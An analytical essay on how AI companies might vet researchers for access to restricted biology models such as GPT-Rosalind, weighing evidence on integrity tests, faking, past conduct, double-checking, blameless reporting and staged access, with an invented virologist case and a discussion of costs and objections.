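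Publishing an attack on the cryptography that protects the internet would make a researcher famous, so withholding one is a real sacrifice. But we can't infer much about the character of the researchers who found these weaknesses, because their employers made the decision after consulting the government closely, and a researcher who published alone would probably have lost her job. The companies also had a stake in the decision, since their own systems need to move to the new standards. They say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but outsiders can't check because the companies won't release the exact dates of discovery.

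Acting together was sensible in itself because two companies that agree on what to disclose avoid the unilateralist's curse between themselves. However, they cannot influence a third group that makes a similar discovery.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued that same week against slowing this research. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, she objects that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies cite her in support of their own policy of continuing to look for weaknesses while restricting what they find. They have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the argument is a good one, because these weaknesses have always existed and nobody can replace a faulty method before learning that it is faulty.

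Two companies found such weaknesses independently, which also suggests that others will. A slowdown might still delay this if rivals depend on the leading companies' ideas, but it would also delay the warning to defenders. Keeping the methods secret likewise offers limited protection. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. A less scrupulous group that needed six months to catch up would do so at around the same time, when many smaller organisations would probably still be using the old cryptography.

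## What an access programme would have to check or require to get safer judgment

After its accidents in 2026, OpenAI added barriers, wider monitoring and a faster way to stop a model. The changes it described affected how its researchers worked rather than how it chose them. An access programme can select people with better judgment, which requires a measure that predicts how they will behave, or it can arrange the work so that poor judgment does less harm, which requires rules that people follow even when busy.

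### Integrity tests

Employers who worry about theft have long given job applicants integrity tests. Overt tests have direct questions about dishonesty, sometimes about what the applicant has stolen. Personality-based tests have a disguised purpose and use questions about traits such as dependability.

*Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992), written for a US defence research centre, combined 665 correlations. It was published in 1993 as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*. Test scores correlated at 0.47 with bad behaviour at work, such as theft, absenteeism and rule-breaking. But many of the studies measured bad behaviour by asking people to admit to it when they took the test. Someone who is frank in one is likely to be frank in the other, so the correlation may partly reflect frankness.

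An access programme would test applicants and then see how they behaved. In studies that did this and measured behaviour by evidence other than confessions, the correlation between test scores and later behaviour was 0.39 for overt tests and 0.29 for personality-based ones. The correlation with detected theft alone was 0.13.

Two decades later, *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) analysed 104 studies that met stricter standards. It found a correlation of 0.32 between test scores and bad behaviour overall, but only 0.15 when the evidence came from employers' records.

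*Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* (Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran, 2012) replied that the new analysis used only part of the available data and counted some scales that weren't integrity tests. *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012) said the analysis confirmed that the tests work. Publishers have an interest in saying so, and their own studies had found correlations with job performance about twice as high as other studies had. But employers' records miss everyone who wasn't caught, so 0.15 is probably too low.

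The table shows what these correlations would mean for a programme that rejected the lowest-scoring fifth of its applicants, if scores and conduct both followed a bell curve.

| Evidence | Correlation | Share of the worst-behaved tenth rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a fifth at random | 0 | 20% |
| Overt tests, detected theft (Ones and colleagues) | 0.13 | 27% |
| All tests, employers' records (Van Iddekinge and colleagues) | 0.15 | 28% |
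| Personality-based tests, applicants' later conduct (Ones and colleagues) | 0.29 | 36% |
| Overt tests, applicants' later conduct (Ones and colleagues) | 0.39 | 43% |
| All tests, including confessions (Ones and colleagues) | 0.47 | 49% |

At 0.39, the worst-behaved tenth would make up about 7% of the people admitted. At 0.15, they would make up 9%, hardly an improvement on 10%. A supermarket hiring thousands of cashiers might still save money this way, but a programme worried about one saboteur would face the base-rate problem that limits polygraphs.

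A company could learn something from an integrity test that it can't learn from a credential such as a doctorate, because the studies that Ones and colleagues cite found almost no correlation between integrity and ability. Ones and colleagues suspected that the tests mostly measure conscientiousness, which includes being careful and responsible. Those traits have more to do with following safety rules than with resisting a bribe.

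### Open-mindedness and forecasting records

Psychologists define "actively open-minded thinking" as a willingness to look for evidence against one's own view and to change one's mind. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, offer a 13-question scale and report that such scales strongly predict performance on reasoning problems. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* describes three studies in which people estimated uncertain quantities. Open-minded thinking predicted how well they did, while grit and enjoyment of thinking did not.

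However, people who score well on these scales show no less myside bias, according to *Metareasoning*, a commentary on this research. That is a serious gap, because a scientist deciding whether her own experiment is safe needs to resist this bias. The scales may help find people who estimate risks accurately, but these studies didn't test whether those people follow safety rules.

A forecasting record is better evidence of accuracy, because forecasts are scored against what actually happened. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent over time, so a good record is unlikely to be just luck. But few virologists have a forecasting record, and accuracy about world events may not carry over to predicting the rare accidents that matter most.

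### Faking and training for the test

On the scale for open-minded thinking, people say whether they agree with statements such as "changing your mind is a sign of weakness" (quoted in *The Ideological Turing Test*). Anyone who wanted access to a model would know to disagree.

Job applicants do seem to shade their answers. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) combined 33 studies and found that applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness than non-applicants. The gap can't be entirely due to conscientious people applying for more jobs, because *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* covers 20 studies in which the same people took a test twice, and they gave more flattering answers when a job was at stake.

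If all applicants exaggerated equally, their ranking would stay the same. *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests* (Tett and Simonet, 2021) describes researchers as divided over how much faking matters. The correlations of 0.39 and 0.29 already reflect whatever faking those applicants did. But someone who planned to misuse a restricted model would have more reason to lie than someone who wanted a job in a shop.

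More intelligent people may also be better at faking personality tests. *The relationship between cognitive ability and personality scores* (2021) found no correlation between ability and conscientiousness when people had nothing to gain, but a correlation of 0.13 when they were applying for something or pretending to. Among real applicants alone it was 0.08, which is too small to matter much. Some tests try to prevent faking by making people choose between two equally flattering statements. On those tests the correlation was 0.31, though this came from only seven samples. Working out which statement an employer would prefer takes reasoning, so a company that used such a test might again be selecting partly for intelligence.

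Applicants can also ask an AI model for help. *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT and found that, without coaching, ChatGPT wasn't consistently better at faking than the adults. *Testing After ChatGPT* (Dabdoub and Pool) found that real applicants' scores barely changed after ChatGPT's release. Both results are reassuring about ordinary hiring, although the models of late 2026 are much more capable.

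Training for a test does no harm if it improves the ability that the test measures. Someone who practises forecasting to get access to a model will probably become a better forecaster, since training improved accuracy in a randomised study. But memorising the right answers to questions about open-mindedness does not make a person more open-minded.

### Past conduct

Past conduct is harder to fake. The best comparison comes from medicine. *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis et al., 2005) compared 235 doctors whom American medical boards had disciplined with 469 who had not been disciplined. About 39% of the disciplined doctors had behaved unprofessionally as students, compared with 19% of the others. Irresponsibility, such as repeatedly missing duties, was a particularly strong warning sign, while poor grades and low admission-test scores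 were much weaker ones.

Even so, most students with a record of unprofessional behaviour were never disciplined as doctors. If boards eventually disciplined 1% of all doctors, they would discipline about 2% of those with such a record and 0.8% of those without one. A bad record is therefore a good reason for closer supervision but a poor one for a lifetime ban.

### Working rules

**Two-person rules.** Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic study in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines when one person checked and 2.12 when two did. If the first nurse was equally careful in both cases, the second caught only 29% of the mistakes.

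Other evidence is weaker still. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* reports that a hospital that moved from two checkers to one recorded four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months a year earlier, but those numbers are too small to support a conclusion. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors.

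One reason is that the second person may not really check. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that nurses skip the second check when they are interrupted, short of staff or convinced that the risk is low. Some checkers just confirm what the first nurse has told them. In aviation, the US National Transportation Safety Board (1994) studied 37 major airline accidents in which the crew had made mistakes. In 31 of them, a crew member had failed to notice or challenge an error. The study covered only accidents, so it can't be used to estimate how often a second pilot prevents one. A student who countersigns her professor's work may also find it hard to object.

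**Independent review.** Cancer specialists often review one another's radiotherapy plans. *Does Peer Review of Radiation Plans Affect Clinical Care?* (2017), a systematic review, found that reviewers recommended changes in about one case in ten. Not every change prevents harm, but the reviewers noticed things the first doctor had missed or judged differently.

The clearest evidence for staged access comes from driving. Many places restrict new drivers, for example by banning them from driving late at night, before they get a full licence. A Cochrane review by Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011) found that these schemes reduced crashes among teenagers. Part of the reduction presumably comes from teenagers driving less rather than from better judgment.

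OpenAI decides from an organisation's application which tier of GPT-Rosalind it qualifies for. Its published rules don't require a period of good conduct in the lower tier first. Such a requirement would let a company observe users before giving them more access.

A hospital's usage logs can show which staff open which patients' records. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information* (2022) followed 444 employees who had looked at records without permission. That night, 219 of them received an e-mail saying the hospital had noticed. Only 4 of those 219 did it again, compared with 90 of the 225 who got no e-mail.

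This is a very large effect for an e-mail, and the recipients had already shown poor ethical restraint. It depended on someone reading the logs promptly. An AI company could also check its logs promptly and e-mail users whose requests don't fit their approved project, but it would learn nothing about what they do in the lab.

**Reporting without blame.** American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system has collected more than a million reports and prompted many safety warnings. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but so much else has changed that nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to the reports.

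A well-run group can also have a worse error record. Amy Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found that hospital units with better leadership recorded more drug errors. Her interviews suggested that nurses in those units were more willing to admit mistakes.

OpenAI's terms may discourage this kind of candour. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks organisations to have reporting channels, such as anonymous ones, and to notify it of any suspected misuse within 24 hours. The same terms let OpenAI end their access at its sole discretion, without a refund. A laboratory that reports a minor breach therefore risks losing the model, which it probably wouldn't if it stayed quiet. OpenAI would lose very little by promising not to punish prompt reports of honest mistakes.

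**Withdrawal of access.** Removing a user prevents that person from misusing the account again. It is less clear whether the threat of removal makes other users more careful, and there seems to be no good trial of this in laboratories. The hospital e-mails suggest that people respond to being noticed even when the penalty is mild. OpenAI can also narrow access to GPT-Rosalind or require a customer to fix a problem. These milder penalties are useful because managers may hesitate to report a colleague if the only possible result is the end of her project.

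Taken together, the evidence is better for watching and reviewing people's work than for testing their character, although much of it comes from hospitals.

### One application

In an invented case, a virologist at an American university has published 90 papers. In the past five years, two of her students have pricked themselves with needles, and she has silenced an airflow alarm to finish an experiment. She has also sent samples to another laboratory without confirming that they were inactive. She reported none of this, and nobody became ill. She now applies for the Research tier of GPT-Rosalind.

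A credential check would approve her. *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, which describes OpenAI's offer of ordinary ChatGPT to academics, asks for a research post and a relevant publication from the past three years, and she would easily qualify. OpenAI also asks about governance for GPT-Rosalind, and its *Request access* lists clear processes for reporting misconduct among the criteria. But her university could have an excellent reporting system that she doesn't use.

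She would probably pass a judgment test too. If she belongs to the worst-behaved tenth of applicants, she would have a 57% chance of passing an integrity test with a correlation of 0.39, and a 72% chance with a correlation of 0.15. She might do very well on reasoning problems, since she criticises other people's papers for a living. Her weakness is how she treats her own experiments when she is in a hurry, which the test doesn't measure. If she failed, the company would have a score but no specific fault to ask her to correct.

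The result of a conduct-based rule would depend on what evidence the reviewer used. If the reviewer only counted official incident reports, the virologist would have a perfect record. A more honest colleague who had reported two needle injuries would look worse, and both would learn not to report incidents.

Under a better rule, the reviewer would count prompt reports in an applicant's favour and check other evidence for unreported breaches. The reviewer could compare the laboratory's alarm records with its incident reports and phone former staff, much as the US biosecurity board recommended. If the records show the silenced alarm with no matching report, and two former students separately describe the needle injuries, the reviewer should let the virologist respond, because the students may hold a grudge or the alarm may have malfunctioned.

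If she has no good explanation, the sensible decision is to refuse the Research tier for now. The company could offer her the Discovery tier on condition that she files the missing reports and has someone outside her group review her plans. She could reapply after a year, which is fairer than a permanent ban and gives her a reason to change. That year would also provide evidence about her conduct that neither her publications nor another test could.

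### Costs and objections

If a company spent 20 hours checking each of 1,000 laboratories, it would need about a dozen full-time reviewers for a year, which a large AI company can afford. The delay could do far more harm than the expense. If each laboratory waited six weeks, they would lose about 115 years of access between them, and some of that time might have gone into work on a vaccine. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Letting applicants use a more restricted tier while they wait would recover much of the lost time, and so would checking only those who want the most permissive models.

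Small and poor institutions would find the requirements hardest to meet. A team of three can't easily separate duties, appoint someone to watch for insider threats and run an anonymous reporting line. Access can also depend on location. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind available to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026, but its plan for individual academic laboratories covers only American universities.

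Companies can reduce this problem without lowering their standards. OpenAI's biodefence programme covers the cost of access and accepts small and non-profit teams, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. Several small laboratories could share a safety officer or review one another's projects, which would also make the reviews more independent. A check on conduct could even help a careful scientist at an unknown university by letting her earn trust without relying on her employer's name.

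Privacy is a harder problem, because a company that phones former colleagues and reads usage logs will learn about illnesses, quarrels and unpublished ideas. Drug companies may refuse to let an AI company read their scientists' questions. A programme could limit its inquiries to safety at work, show applicants what it has found and delete the material after a fixed period. It could also let the applicant's institution hold the logs and release them only when something looks wrong, although this would rely on managers who may themselves be the problem. Some loss of privacy is unavoidable, and it is easier to justify for a model that could help cause an epidemic than for one that summarises papers.

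The last objection is that nobody checks the people who decide who gets access. An AI company earns money from the customers it approves and may be reluctant to refuse a large one. Its reviewers can be as biased or overconfident as anyone else. Applicants may not learn why they were rejected. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* tells unsuccessful teams that it receives too many proposals to give detailed feedback.

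Governments already do some of this better when they control access to dangerous pathogens. The US select agent programme publishes how many people it refuses and on what grounds, and it lets them appeal. AI companies could do the same and send appeals to a panel they don't employ. They could also test their reviewers by mixing in invented applications, some with hidden safety breaches like the virologist's, and publish how many of those breaches the reviewers caught.
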